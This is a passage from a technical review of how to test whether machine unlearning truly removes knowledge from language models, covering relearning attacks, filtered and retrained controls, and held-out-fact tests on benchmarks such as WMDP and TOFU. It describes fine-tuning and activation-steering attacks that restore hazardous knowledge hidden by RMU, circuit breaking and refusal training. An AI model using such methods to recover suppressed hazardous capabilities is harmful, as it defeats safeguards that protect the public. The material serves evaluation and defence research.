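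The attack consisted of two passes through WMDP's biology forget corpus, a total of 305 million tokens in about 10,000 steps. O'Brien and colleagues attacked each model four times, twice by fine-tuning all its weights and twice with LoRA, and the published curves show the average. They scored the models on cleaned versions of the WMDP questions that are harder to answer by guessing. They report that the filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as existing safeguards added after training. All the models trained on the same papers for the same number of steps, so neither fresh learning from those papers nor practice with their style explains why the circuit-broken models scored so much higher than the filtered ones. Most likely, circuit breaking had left much of the knowledge in place.

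A second attack makes this more certain. O'Brien and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, in place of the biology papers. The circuit-broken models soon regained their hazardous knowledge, while the filtered models' scores did not change. If the Wikipedia articles had contained the answers, the filtered models should have improved too. Because $N$ did not rise, nothing needs to be subtracted from the circuit-broken models' gains, and practically all of those gains were recovery.

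The attack with biology papers leaves more doubt about how much latent knowledge was recovered. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately filtered too much rather than too little, so part of the circuit-broken models' lead probably comes from ordinary biology that the filtered models had missed. The weak filter partly provides a narrower control, but only in the last 50 billion tokens.

It is also unclear whether the filtered models improved when fine-tuned on biology papers because they learned new material or because the fine-tuning strengthened fragments from documents that the filter had missed. Fine-tuning on WikiText restored the circuit-broken models' performance but did not improve the filtered models, which is evidence against the filtered models having many hidden facts.

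### How much a filtered model already knows

The comparison assumes that $N$ comes from a model without the target knowledge. If the filter missed some documents containing that knowledge, the control also recovers facts during the attack, so $N$ rises too fast and $U - N$ is too small. An unlearning method that only hid much of the knowledge may then appear to have removed almost all of it. Missed documents therefore strengthen a finding of excess recovery, because the true difference would be larger, but they weaken a finding of no excess recovery.

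Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, show how much unwanted data a filter can miss. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and aimed to preserve knowledge of biology, a neighbouring subject. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on unfiltered text, on text from which a classifier had removed whole medical documents, or on text in which the classifier had identified individual medical tokens. They either replaced those tokens with a blank marker or left them visible but did not train the model to predict them. Medical sentences often occur in documents about something else, and only a token-level filter can remove them without losing the whole document.

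Rathi and Radford measured the effect of filtering by estimating how much compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as the filtered one. The largest model trained on text with the medical tokens blanked out did no better than an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Both models would loosely be called never-trained on medicine, though the document-filtered one had evidently learned far more of it. After further training on multiple-choice questions from other subjects, the token-filtered model scored around chance on two medical exams and showed no noticeable loss on the subjects the researchers wanted to keep.

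These ratios describe the models before any attack, so they are not relearning times. Rathi and Radford report that filtering was ten times as robust to fine-tuning as a state-of-the-art unlearning method. That is the same order of magnitude as the six- to sevenfold difference in Shilov and colleagues' Wikipedia experiment, but the subjects, model sizes and attacks differ too much for a closer comparison. The strict Wikipedia filter removed three more subjects than the weak one, yet relearning took only 8% longer, which suggests that the exact boundary need not matter much.

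Researchers can also estimate how much target data an imperfect control has effectively learned from. In another experiment, Shilov and colleagues used simple children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the target. They trained a series of ordinary models on all the English and increasing amounts of Spanish, and measured how Spanish prediction error changed with the number of Spanish tokens seen. They then compared these models with one trained using selective gradient masking. Its training data had included 144 million Spanish tokens that nobody had labelled as Spanish, but after the researchers zeroed the reserved weights, it predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000. The same comparison would work for a filtered model, and reporting the equivalent number of tokens is more useful to readers than only calling the model "filtered". However, it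 requires many training runs, which is practical for a model with 64 million weights but hardly so for one with 6.9 billion.

### Retrained models for invented facts

When the facts are invented, the control can be exact and take little compute. TOFU is a benchmark of questions and answers about fictitious authors. Researchers fine-tune an existing model on it, then make the model unlearn some of the authors. The control, called the retrained model, is the same starting model fine-tuned on only the remaining authors. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) put such retrained models through the same attacks as the unlearned ones. They measured extraction strength, which is 1 minus the smallest share of an answer that a model must be given before it completes the rest correctly. A model that produces the whole answer without being given any of it scores 1.

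The attacker made one pass through the retain set, the forget set or both. The table gives the retrained model's scores after each attack. The rows below them give the excess recovery of five unlearning methods, calculated from the scores that Chen and colleagues report for Llama-3.2-3B. Their own method, forget-retain pruning, zeroes the weights that matter more for the forget set than for the retain set.

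| | Attack on retain set | Attack on forget set | Attack on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model's score | 0.071 | 0.085 | 0.082 |
| Excess: gradient ascent | 0.260 | 0.137 | 0.415 |
| Excess: gradient difference | 0.309 | 0.369 | 0.471 |
| Excess: negative preference optimization | 0.037 | 0.090 | 0.199 |
| Excess: RMU | 0.052 | 0.054 | 0.673 |
| Excess: forget-retain pruning | 0.025 | 0.022 | 0.065 |

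The retrained model hardly improved from its starting score of 0.064, even when the attack contained the test answers, because one pass was too little to teach it those answers. Nearly all of the unlearned models' score above that low level after the attack therefore comes from their earlier training. The RMU model reached 0.755 after the attack on both sets. Chen and colleagues don't report attacking the base model, so $B$ is missing, but extraction strength can't exceed 1, so the index for RMU is at least 0.673/0.918, or 0.73.

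Testing RMU with a single attack can be misleading. An evaluator who attacked it with only the retain set, or only the forget set, would have found an excess of about 0.05 and might have concluded that RMU nearly matched retraining. Forget-retain pruning came closest to the retrained model under all three attacks, but it lost some general usefulness, scoring 0.570 after the attack on both sets, compared with 0.651 for the retrained model.

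An average over the whole test can also hide where the excess comes from. In *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) found that a retrained Llama-2-7B gave the removed TOFU answers widely differing probabilities, since the retained data make some of them easier to guess. The retrained model also still answers questions about the removed data. When they asked it which book by one invented author best reflected his father's work as a radiologist, it named a non-existent one, "The X-Ray of Shadows". Comparing the unlearned and retrained models question by question therefore makes sense. An unlearned model that does much better than the retrained one on the least guessable answers has probably kept those facts, even if its average is unremarkable.

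### Tuning the attack and counting training runs

The best fine-tuning settings can differ between models, especially the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights. Recovering a hidden fact may take only a small adjustment, while learning a subject from nothing may need larger steps. If an experimenter tunes the attack on the unlearned model and reuses the settings on the never-trained one, $N$ may come out too low, creating the appearance of excess recovery where there is none. Tuning only on the never-trained model can instead hide latent knowledge. Experimenters can address both problems by running the same search over settings for every model and comparing the best results.

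Lee and colleagues attacked each model with ten learning rates spanning a factor of a thousand and plotted the most successful attack at each point on the curve. The resulting curve may not match any single run. However, the base model trained to imitate the oracle also relearned faster at every individual learning rate, so their conclusion does not depend on selecting the best attack at each point. O'Brien and colleagues used one learning rate throughout and averaged the results of full fine-tuning and LoRA, which is adequate for gaps as large as theirs but less so for small ones.

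The best score from many attempts tends to be too high, because it is partly luck. If ten settings are equally good and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best score will be about 3 points too high on average. When both models go through the same search, these errors roughly cancel, unless one model does well at eight settings and the other at only one. Choosing the setting on one set of questions and reporting the score on another avoids the problem.

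An attack can also be too weak to work on any model, even when its training text contains the answers. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the model unlearned by gradient ascent recovered less when fine-tuned on the forget set than on the retain set, which didn't contain the answers. The forget set was small, so one pass took only about 50 steps. Gradient ascent had also damaged the model's general abilities, and the retain set repaired them better. The low score after the attack on the forget set therefore reflected the attack more than the model's knowledge.

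A good check is to run the attack on a model known to hide the target knowledge, such as the base model that Lee and colleagues trained to imitate their oracle. If the attack doesn't recover the knowledge there, its failure on another model is not evidence that the knowledge is absent.

These curves come from few pretraining runs. The shaded band around each curve in O'Brien and colleagues' plots covers the four attacks on a given pretrained model, not the variation between pretraining runs. Lee and colleagues trained one base model and one oracle for each target, so the five random seeds in their plots of UNDO's robustness aren't separate pretraining runs. Chen and colleagues used a single seed at every stage and averaged over three sizes of forget set, which are different tasks rather than repetitions of one. Only Shilov and colleagues report averages over three independent runs for their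 Wikipedia models.

Three runs are probably enough to support the main findings. Chance differences between training runs are very unlikely to explain a sixfold gap in relearning time, or an extraction strength of 0.755 against 0.082. Smaller gaps are less reliable. The strictly filtered Wikipedia model took 350 steps to relearn biology and the weakly filtered one took 325, but with only three runs there is little reason to believe that the order would be the same if the experiment were repeated.

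## Fine-tuning on data that do not contain the answers

Experimenters seldom have a version of a released model that was trained without the tested facts, to use as a comparison. They can partly do without one by fine-tuning on text that doesn't contain the answers. Suppose the tested fact is the year the World Health Organization was founded, and the attack fine-tunes the model on football reports. The model can't learn the year from those reports, so if it gives the right year more reliably afterwards, the year was probably already in its weights.

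Deeb and Roger's criterion makes the argument exact. Suppose the attack's text would have been the same, word for word, whatever the true answer $Y$ was. The attacked weights $\theta'$ then depend on $Y$ only through the unlearned weights $U(\theta)$, and no further processing can add information about $Y$ that those weights lacked:

$$I(\theta', Y) \le I(U(\theta), Y).$$

If unlearning removed the fact, the right-hand side is zero, and the model can only guess, however long the attacker trains it.

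Fine-tuning on data without the answers can also raise a score by giving the model practice with the test. On four-option questions, practice may bring a damaged model up to the chance level of 25%, but no higher if the facts can't be guessed. Many WMDP questions are partly guessable, so practice can raise scores further on that benchmark. An attack without the answers rules out fresh learning of the tested facts, but the rise may come from stored knowledge, practice or both.

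### Image classifiers with an exact control

Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) combined this kind of attack with exact retraining in *From Dormant to Deleted*. They used small image classifiers, networks that assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, because they could specify exactly which pictures to forget and retraining was feasible. Their main experiments used a ResNet-18 network and CIFAR-10, a dataset with 50,000 training pictures in ten classes. The forget set contained 500 pictures, either all of airplanes or from all ten classes.

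A classifier recognises a typical photograph of an airplane whether or not that photograph was in its training data. The retrained model correctly classified nearly all typical pictures and nearly all randomly chosen ones, so an attack using those pictures could not reveal retained knowledge. Siddiqui and colleagues therefore concentrated on atypical pictures. The retrained model got slightly less than half of the atypical airplanes right, and several unlearning methods lowered the original model's accuracy to about that level. These methods included circuit breaking, random relabelling (which trains the model on the forgotten pictures with random labels) and SCRUB (which pushes the model's outputs on those pictures away from its old ones).

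The attack fine-tuned the models for ten more passes through the retain set, which contains none of the forgotten pictures. The unlearned models' accuracy on the forgotten pictures rose from about 50% to nearly 100%, while the retrained model's stayed at about 50%, even after 300 passes in a longer run.

The control and unlearned models trained on the same retained pictures and went through the same fine-tuning, so they had the same practice at the task and the same chance to learn about odd-looking airplanes from those pictures. Only the unlearned models had ever seen the forgotten pictures, so the rise must have come from some trace of those pictures that remained in the weights.

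When the forget set contained pictures from all ten classes, fine-tuning again returned models unlearned with several methods to nearly 100% accuracy on it, while the retrained model's accuracy stayed very low. A bias towards one class can't explain this result, though it could explain high accuracy on a forget set of airplanes, where "airplane" is always the right answer. Some of the unlearned models did score 100% on the airplane set after collapsing into a single answer when Siddiqui and colleagues stored the models' weights at very low precision.

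### Distance from the original weights

Some methods withstood the attack better, notably those that fine-tune on the retain set while penalising large weights. Siddiqui and colleagues found that these methods had moved the weights further from the base model in Euclidean distance, $\lVert \theta_u - \theta \rVert_2$, while the methods that failed worst had hardly moved them.

A related measure averages the two sets of weights in varying proportions and tests each resulting model. Accuracy collapsed partway between the base model and the retrained one, so the two were separate solutions with a barrier between them. There was no barrier between the base model and the SCRUB model. The distance between the weights predicted resistance to the attack more reliably than the barrier did. One new method, designed to create a barrier, did so but left the weights fairly close to the originals, and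 it resisted the attack less well than two methods that increased the distance. One of these rewards distance directly, and the other adds random noise to every weight and then repairs the model on the retain set. Both were much harder to reverse than the older methods, but they lost some accuracy on new pictures.

A small distance between the weights of the original and modified networks is a useful warning sign, but a large distance doesn't prove that knowledge was removed. Renumbering a network's hidden units, along with their connections, can move the weights a long way without changing any output. The renumbered network would still contain everything the original did.

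The classifier result shows that fine-tuning on data without the forgotten items can bring them back, but we can't predict from it how often this will happen in language models. The classifier was trained on each picture 300 times, whereas a fact about a virus may appear in many documents in different words. Other researchers had also restored unlearned knowledge in language models just by storing the weights at lower precision, but Siddiqui and colleagues found that this did not work on the classifiers.

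When they fine-tuned on new pictures of the same kinds instead of the retained ones, the model recovered the forgotten pictures somewhat less strongly. This suggests that an outsider's attack may understate what a model stores, because someone attacking a released language model rarely has its original training text. In Chen and colleagues' experiment with invented authors, fine-tuning on the retain set likewise left some unlearned language models well above the retrained one.

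### Ten passages of biology

The language-model experiments that established this kind of attack date from 2024 and had no retrained model for comparison. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) attacked the RMU version of Zephyr-7B. After fine-tuning on ten samples from the retain set, the model reached 61.6%, compared with 64.4% for the base model. Feng and colleagues mistakenly report this result as 62.4% after fine-tuning on five retain-set samples; in the original table, those five samples come from the forget set.

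The corrected result supports nearly the same conclusion. The ten samples were passages of at most 1,024 tokens each, and the model answered about 400 more questions correctly after training on them. Even if the passages had been entirely about the test, they would have contained only about 25 tokens per additional correct answer. They were also running text rather than multiple-choice questions, so practice with the test's format is an unlikely explanation too.

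Łucki and colleagues ran the same attack on two other versions of Zephyr. One had gone through negative preference optimization (NPO), and they had trained the other to refuse questions on the subject using direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard safety training method. Refusal training isn't meant to remove facts, so the DPO model is a check that the attack can uncover knowledge where it exists.

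| Version of Zephyr-7B | Before attack | After ten retain-set samples |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 61.6% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 52.7% |
| DPO (refusal training) | 27.9% | 57.0% |

The RMU model recovered more than the model that had only learned to refuse. The other two rows are harder to interpret, because for those models Łucki and colleagues had turned the retained papers into multiple-choice questions, and some of the gain could come from practice at answering such questions. NPO looks the most resistant of the three here, but it had also lowered the model's general MMLU score by six points.

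They confirmed the RMU result without any training. They estimated the direction in which RMU shifts the activations at each layer and subtracted it while the model was answering, which raised the score to 64.7%. That version used activations from the base model, which might have carried some knowledge into the unlearned model. A version that instead compared the unlearned model's own activations on hazardous questions and harmless text reached 52.5% or 54.6%, depending on the harmless text. Subtracting a direction can hardly teach a model several hundred facts, so most of them must have already been in the weights.

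Later work has supported this reading of RMU and circuit breaking, most clearly O'Brien and colleagues' WikiText attack, which restored knowledge in circuit-broken models but left filtered ones unchanged. Feng and colleagues questioned how far such results generalise. They took an NPO model unlearned on multiple-choice questions and an RMU model unlearned on papers, and fine-tuned each on retained biology in both forms. Recovery tended to need fewer samples when the fine-tuning text had the same form as the unlearning text. A tester who uses a different form may therefore see little recovery in a model that still has the facts.

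### Text that is related but gives nothing away

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, explicitly required that the fine-tuning text contain no direct answer to any test question, though the text could cover the same subject as a question. They criticised Lynch and colleagues' Harry Potter attack because the first three novels directly answer some of the test questions.

Their clearest result comes from TOFU, a benchmark of fictitious authors. They made the small model Phi-1.5 unlearn ten of these authors by gradient ascent, then fine-tuned it on questions about them after removing every question that named a particular book. For one invented Kuwaiti writer, the base model could name the novel *Le Petit Sultan*. The unlearned model answered "Tensor Law", but after the attack it gave the right title again, though the fine-tuning text had not mentioned it. After light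 unlearning, the attack recovered more than 70% of such titles. It recovered fewer after heavier unlearning, and fine-tuning for more than 40 steps made the results worse. Because the books are invented, practice at answering questions could not have supplied their titles, so the light unlearning must have left them in the weights.

The evidence on hazardous biology is weaker than the scores make it appear. Hu and colleagues collected public articles related to 15 WMDP questions, had GPT write paragraphs of general background from them, and fine-tuned unlearned models on those paragraphs. They then asked the models 70 WMDP questions without the answer options, and a language model graded the replies from 1 to 10. For a model unlearned with one version of gradient ascent, the average grade rose from 1.67 to 5.2, compared with 5.92 for the base model. But the grade depends heavily on whether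 a reply is relevant and readable. In one published example, the base model declined to help, offered some general information and received an 8. The unlearned models often produced gibberish, so fine-tuning on any clear prose about biology could have raised their grades without restoring any hazardous facts. A control model never trained on those facts, damaged and then fine-tuned in the same way, would have shown how much of the rise came from more readable replies.

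In these experiments, RMU models recovered on multiple-choice questions but not on sentence completion. Feng and colleagues saw a similar gap between the two ways of scoring. The recovered knowledge may be enough to pick the right option but not to write the answer, or the attack may have been too weak to repair the model's writing.

Hu and colleagues also tested how closely the fine-tuning text must be related to the target. They had Llama-2-7B memorise long lists of first names in which "Mark" repeatedly followed "Anthony", and then unlearn them until it never produced the pair. Fine-tuning on lists that broke off at "Anthony" brought "Mark" back in every test if the pair had occurred seven times in the original lists, but never if it had occurred once. When they compared different texts, English lists ending in "Anthony" succeeded 100% of the time, English women's names 20%, and both Japanese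 text ending in "Anthony" and gibberish 9%. Mark is a common name, and a model that had never seen these lists might sometimes write it after Anthony, so the lowest figures mean little without a control. The fall from 100% to 20% is too large to be explained this way.

### Addresses that faded without unlearning

A model can also lose facts that nobody tried to remove, because later training covers other things. In *Sleeping Secrets*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this in language models that had learned 3,000 pairs of names and e-mail addresses from the public archive of the energy company Enron. After further training on Wikipedia text, GPT-2 Medium could give only 42 of 100 test addresses. The researchers had it guess addresses for the people in the test, then fine-tuned it on the 50 guesses to which it assigned the highest probability. It then gave an average of 63 correct test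 addresses over three runs.

Some of the guesses may have been correct, so the text used in this attack could contain answers. It still isn't fresh learning in the sense used here, because any information about an address came from the model's own weights. Li and colleagues needed to rule out the possibility that the model had merely rehearsed answers it could already produce. In their Unseen-Identity Control, the model guessed addresses for people who appeared neither in its training pairs nor in the test. No test address appeared in 1,500 guesses or in the 150 used for fine-tuning. The model's score still rose from 42% to 57.3%, and the larger GPT-2 Large's score rose from 55% to 69%.

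The control prevents the model from rehearsing the tested names and addresses, but the model could still learn a pattern. Li and colleagues derived the names from the addresses, so "alice.smith" before the @ sign became Alice Smith. The model could therefore work out many addresses from the name and a familiar company domain. Fine-tuning on other people's addresses could strengthen that pattern and help the model construct addresses it had never memorised. Shuffling the names in the attack made no difference to the main result, which also suggests that fine-tuning restored a general way of answering more than individual facts.

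Li and colleagues acknowledge this gap, and a further experiment only partly closes it. They trained a matching model without the 100 test pairs, and it got 13 of them right. When they added the LoRA matrices they had trained on the first model, the score was still 13. This resembles the control with Siddiqui and colleagues' retrained classifier, but the matrices came from the attack that used the real test names, not from the Unseen-Identity Control. They had also been fitted to another model's weights and might not work on these. The score was exactly 13 in all three runs, and in three more with randomly chosen guesses, so the added matrices may have had hardly any effect. Repeating the whole attack on the never-exposed model, with the unseen names, would be a better test.

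The attack recovered nothing when the facts followed no pattern. Li and colleagues paired invented names with random strings, and a model that had once known 95% of the pairs fell to 1% after further training and stayed there after the attack. The model may have lost the pairs, or the attack may have failed because a model that can't produce plausible guesses can't generate useful training text for itself. The attack also failed on models unlearned with NPO, one of which stayed at exactly 32%, whereas Łucki and colleagues' NPO model had gained 23 points from ten samples. The two experiments used different models, facts and attacks, so the failure in one is poor evidence that NPO removes knowledge.

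### How to establish that a text is unrelated

The argument depends on the claim that the attack's text would have been the same whatever the answers were. Łucki and colleagues rely on WMDP's division into forget and retain sets, which they call disjoint by definition. But the division separates documents, and documents in different sets can contain the same fact. Hu and colleagues removed text with particular keywords, and *Sleeping Secrets* includes a search for exact answers. Such searches miss paraphrases and clues from which a model could work out the answer. Feng and colleagues ask for independence, which is stricter than the absence of shared documents, and they found that even TOFU's invented authors do not meet that standard.

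The effect of an overlap depends on whether the model had already trained on the text. New text can teach the model the overlapping facts, and more text can teach more of them. The result with ten passages is therefore better evidence than another result from the same experiments, in which 1,000 retained samples fully restored all three versions of Zephyr. A thousand samples can amount to a million tokens of biology, which could contain many more of the answers.

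If the overlapping text was in the original retain set, a retrained model would have learned from it too. Unlearning may have damaged that permitted knowledge, as RMU did when it reduced Zephyr's score on ordinary virology questions to chance. Fine-tuning on retained biology can then repair it, which helps with any WMDP question that ordinary biology is enough to answer. This recovers stored knowledge, but it isn't a failure of unlearning, because the developer never wanted that knowledge removed. Nobody has a retrained Zephyr, so we don't know how much of the 32-point gain comes from ordinary biology and how much from hazardous biology.

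A tester without a never-trained model can discard the questions that the attack's text helps to answer, use as little text as possible, and repeat the attack with text from more distant subjects. However, in the experiment with first names, recovery fell steeply as the text became less related to the target. Text distant enough to rule out fresh learning may therefore fail to recover what a model has stored, so the facts may still be in the model even if the score doesn't rise after such an attack.

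## Testing with held-out facts

Deeb and Roger designed a test whose fine-tuning text is much closer to the removed knowledge but still doesn't contain the answers. The attacker fine-tunes the unlearned model on some of the removed facts, and the evaluator asks about others of the same kind. Suppose the developer tried to remove the dates of historical events. The attacker might train the model on the fact that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975, and the evaluator might ask when the arcade game Pac-Man came out, which can't be inferred from the training fact.

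### How the test works

The evaluator first collects facts that the base model knows. The facts must be independent, meaning that someone who had all but one of them, plus the rest of the training data, still couldn't guess the missing one. The developer then applies unlearning to all of them. The evaluator randomly splits the facts into a larger set, $T$, and a smaller set, $V$, then fine-tunes the unlearned model on $T$ and tests it on $V$. Deeb and Roger call this attack "retraining on T", or RTT.

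Unlearning has to cover both $T$ and $V$. If it only trained the model to withhold facts of this kind, fine-tuning on $T$ trains the model to produce them again, and the change may carry over to $V$. If the developer had unlearned only $V$, the model would never have withheld the facts in $T$, so training on them might not undo the suppression of $V$.

The evaluator doesn't need a retrained model for comparison, because that model's score is predictable. It has never seen the facts in $V$, and $T$ contains no information about them, so it would have to guess. On four-option questions it would score about 25% both before and after the attack. Excess recovery is therefore the unlearned model's score on $V$ after the attack, minus 25 points. The inequality from the previous section also applies to $T$, which would have been the same whatever the answers in $V$ were.

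Held-out-fact tests also avoid a weakness of relearning curves, where vocabulary that survived unlearning can be mistaken for recovered facts. That vocabulary doesn't help the model choose among four equally plausible answers.

Deeb and Roger express the developer's goal as a contest with the attacker:

$$U^* = \arg\min_U\; \max_{\text{Attack}}\; \mathbb{E}_{(V,T)}\Big[\text{Accuracy}_V\big(\text{Attack}_T(U_{T\cup V}(\theta))\big)\Big].$$

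The innermost step of the formula unlearns $T$ and $V$ together from the base model with weights $\theta$. An attacker who has the facts in $T$ then alters the resulting weights, and the evaluator measures accuracy on $V$, averaged over random splits. The attacker looks for the attack that maximizes this average, while the developer looks for the unlearning method $U^*$ that makes that maximum as low as possible.

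The formula takes the maximum over a set of attacks, and RTT is only one of them, so RTT's result is a lower limit on what an attacker could recover.

### Four sets of facts

Deeb and Roger wanted facts that were independent, that the model already knew from pretraining, and that resembled what developers want to remove. No dataset meets all three conditions fully, so they used four:

| Dataset | Example of a fact | Where the model learned it |
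|---|---|---|
| Years | Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975 | Pretraining |
| MMLU | The moving-coil circuit of a dynamometer wattmeter should have high resistance | Pretraining |
| WMDP-Deduped | Linux's "seccomp" mode restricts the system calls a process can make | Pretraining |
| Random Birthdays | Aidan Li was born in 1965 | Fine-tuning |

The Years dataset covers major events of the twentieth century, with wrong options close to the correct year. The wrong options for the Juan Carlos question were 1971, 1973 and 1978, so a rough sense of history isn't enough to answer it. For MMLU, the researchers sorted the 58 subjects into ten categories that share little information. Four categories made up $T$, one made up $V$ and the other five served as the retain set.

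WMDP is closest to the real purpose of unlearning, but its questions overlap. Some are near-duplicates, such as two about the same program file in the 2014 Jeep Cherokee, and others share a template, such as asking which inputs make a piece of code return a given value. Training on some of these could help a model answer the rest even if it had no hidden knowledge. Deeb and Roger used keywords to remove the template questions and a measure of similarity in meaning to remove near-duplicates. They kept 785 of the 3,260 questions on biology and cybersecurity. The filter was aggressive, and most of the discarded questions probably would not have skewed the test.

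Random Birthdays pairs made-up names with random birth years. Because the years are random, the facts are independent of each other, which is hard to guarantee with real facts. However, no model knows them from pretraining, so Deeb and Roger had to fine-tune the base model on them before unlearning.

Each dataset was large enough for five parts of 157 questions. In each run, four parts (628 questions) formed $T$ and the remaining one formed $V$.

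### Unlearning and attacking Llama 3 8B

Most of the experiments used Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta with eight billion weights. Deeb and Roger applied gradient difference, RMU and a method they call random incorrect answer, which trains the model on a false statement for each wrong option. For the Spanish example, it trains the model on separate sentences dating the accession to 1971, 1973 and 1978.

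They unlearned facts using plain sentences that GPT-4o had written from the questions, but used multiple-choice questions for the attack and the test, because unlearning should remove a fact, not just the model's ability to answer in one format. The format affected the methods differently. Gradient difference worked best when unlearning, attack and test all used multiple choice and the unlearning loss covered only the answer. RMU did better than gradient difference when the unlearning data were WMDP's own corpora, which cover the subject but don't necessarily contain the tested facts.

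Any of these methods, applied strongly enough, will damage a model so badly that it fails every test. Deeb and Roger therefore set the strength of each method so that accuracy on the retain questions fell by no more than 5% of its original value. For example, a model that began at 60% had to score at least 57% afterward.

They attacked each model with six learning rates for up to six passes through $T$, took the best score on $V$ and averaged it over two choices of $V$. Sampling error from the 314 questions is at most about 5.5 points either way. Selecting the best score on the test questions also raises the result a little, so a model with no knowledge of $V$ will tend to score a few points above 25%. This matters for a score of 30% but hardly for one of 60%.

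### The recovery rate

Deeb and Roger summarise each result as a ratio:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after RTT}}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after RTT}}.$$

The original model goes through the attack as well, so any benefit from practice with multiple choice appears above and below the line.

The ratio can't be expected to fall to zero, because a model that knows nothing still guesses right a quarter of the time. If the original model scores 65% after RTT, complete removal gives a recovery rate of about $25/65$, or 38%. The index from the section on relearning curves corrects for this when 25% takes the place of the never-trained model's score. In the same example, a recovery rate of 88% means that the unlearned model scored 57.2%, and the index is

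$$\frac{57.2 - 25}{65 - 25} \approx 0.81.$$

So about four-fifths of the original model's advantage over guessing survived. The uncorrected ratio is most misleading at the low end, where 38% is the best possible result but can be mistaken for a partial failure.

Despite its name, the recovery rate doesn't depend on how much unlearning lowered accuracy. A method that changed nothing would have a recovery rate of 100%. The random incorrect answer method lowered accuracy less than the other two methods, so part of its high recovery rate reflects knowledge it never suppressed.

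For the three datasets of pretraining knowledge, every recovery rate was at least 88%. RMU and gradient difference had lowered accuracy substantially before the attack, and fine-tuning on $T$ restored it to near its original level on questions whose answers were not in $T$, so most of the information had stayed in the weights. RTT also recovered most of the lost accuracy in the Zephyr-7B model that Li and colleagues had unlearned with RMU and released, so the result doesn't depend on Deeb and Roger applying RMU badly. The attack also worked on a model protected by RepNoise, a method meant to obstruct fine-tuning.

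To test whether the 5% limit had made the methods less effective, Deeb and Roger repeated the experiments with limits of 10% and 30%, and with no limit. On Years, they increased the strength of RMU until the model's accuracy on the retain questions had dropped to 25%, no better than guessing. The attack still restored much of the model's knowledge of the dates, so RMU had destroyed the model's general usefulness before it removed the facts.

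### The birthdays

In the first version of the paper, the attack recovered the random birthdays much as it did the other facts. An ICLR conference reviewer then asked about duplicate names, and Deeb and Roger found that a few names appeared more than once with different birthdays. They replaced the duplicates with new, unique pairs and reran the experiments.

The correction reversed the result for two of the methods. The recovery rate on the birthdays was under 35% after unlearning with gradient difference or random incorrect answer, but it remained high after unlearning with RMU. Guessing alone would give a rate of about 25%, because the original model should score near 100% on birthdays it has memorised. A model that had never learned the birthdays reached at most 31.2% accuracy after the same fine-tuning. Gradient difference and random incorrect answer therefore appear to have removed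 most of the birthdays from the model.

Deeb and Roger don't explain how a few duplicates could produce such a large false recovery. Simple leakage probably didn't cause it, because a duplicate in $T$ would teach the model the wrong year for the name in $V$. One guess is that the conflicting entries changed how the model stored the birthdays or how unlearning affected them.

RTT recovered birthdays that Deeb and Roger had deliberately hidden by training and unlearning different layers of the model, so a general weakness on facts learned by fine-tuning can't explain its failure to recover the corrected birthdays either.

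### Planted and pretrained knowledge

The corrected birthdays suggest that tests on facts planted by fine-tuning, such as those about TOFU's fictitious authors, can make a method look much better than it would on the knowledge developers worry about. Gradient difference scored under 35% on planted birthdays and at least 88% on dates from pretraining, in the same model and under the same attack.

*Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) found a similar difference in models that take both pictures and text. It compared real faces with synthetic identities, and real landmarks with fictitious ones, after fine-tuning had taught the models the invented items. In both LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, performance on the invented items collapsed within the first pass of unlearning, while performance on the real ones declined much more slowly. This shows that planted knowledge is easier to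 suppress, but it is weaker evidence about storage than a held-out-fact test, because a score can fall quickly without the knowledge leaving the weights.

The paper's explanation is that synthetic facts are relatively isolated, whereas pretraining connects a real fact with much else the model has learned. Isolation may not be the whole reason, because the exact year of an event also seems fairly isolated, yet RTT recovered the Years dataset about as well as the others. Fine-tuning may also store facts in a shallower way that later training can easily undo.

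Neither experiment distinguishes between these explanations, because in both, the invented facts were also the fine-tuned ones. A researcher could separate the two by mixing invented birthdays into a small model's pretraining data, training the model to unlearn them, and running the same attack.

Unlearning doesn't always remove planted facts, though. RMU left the birthdays recoverable, and in Chen and colleagues' experiment on TOFU, models unlearned by gradient difference scored far above the retrained model after an attack. Planted facts are an easy test, so there is little reason to expect a method that fails on them to do better on pretraining knowledge.

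### Facts and skills

The test requires facts that an evaluator can separate from one another, but much of what a developer might want to remove can't be separated this way. Deeb and Roger give the example of coding, where any set of exercises large enough to serve as $T$ would teach a model syntax and common patterns that it needs for $V$. A higher score on $V$ could then come from fresh learning, so the evaluator would again need a never-trained model, as Lee and colleagues had for multiplication and division.

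The same limit applies to dangerous subjects. A held-out-fact test can establish whether a model still stores particular facts about pathogens or software, but not whether it has kept the ability to plan an experiment or find a new flaw in a program. Deeb and Roger removed the skill-based questions from WMDP, but some of the closest pairs among the remaining questions still look related. For example, one question is about hiding code from a decompiler, a tool that reconstructs a program's source, and another is about tricking a decompiler into showing a misleading function call.

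Deeb and Roger also concede that safety doesn't require complete removal, since a model would be safe enough if nobody could access the facts in its weights. They prefer the stricter standard because inaccessibility is hard to test, and past evaluations have often overestimated it. They ask developers of new methods to state whether they aim to remove information or only to make it harder to reach.

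### A stricter limit on damage

Sondej and Yang (2025) applied the test to WMDP in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* and got a more hopeful result. They unlearned all the facts from Llama-3.1-8B, retrained it on 80% of them and tested it on the other 20%. They point out that this attack is also realistic, since it doesn't assume the attacker has the developer's whole forget set.

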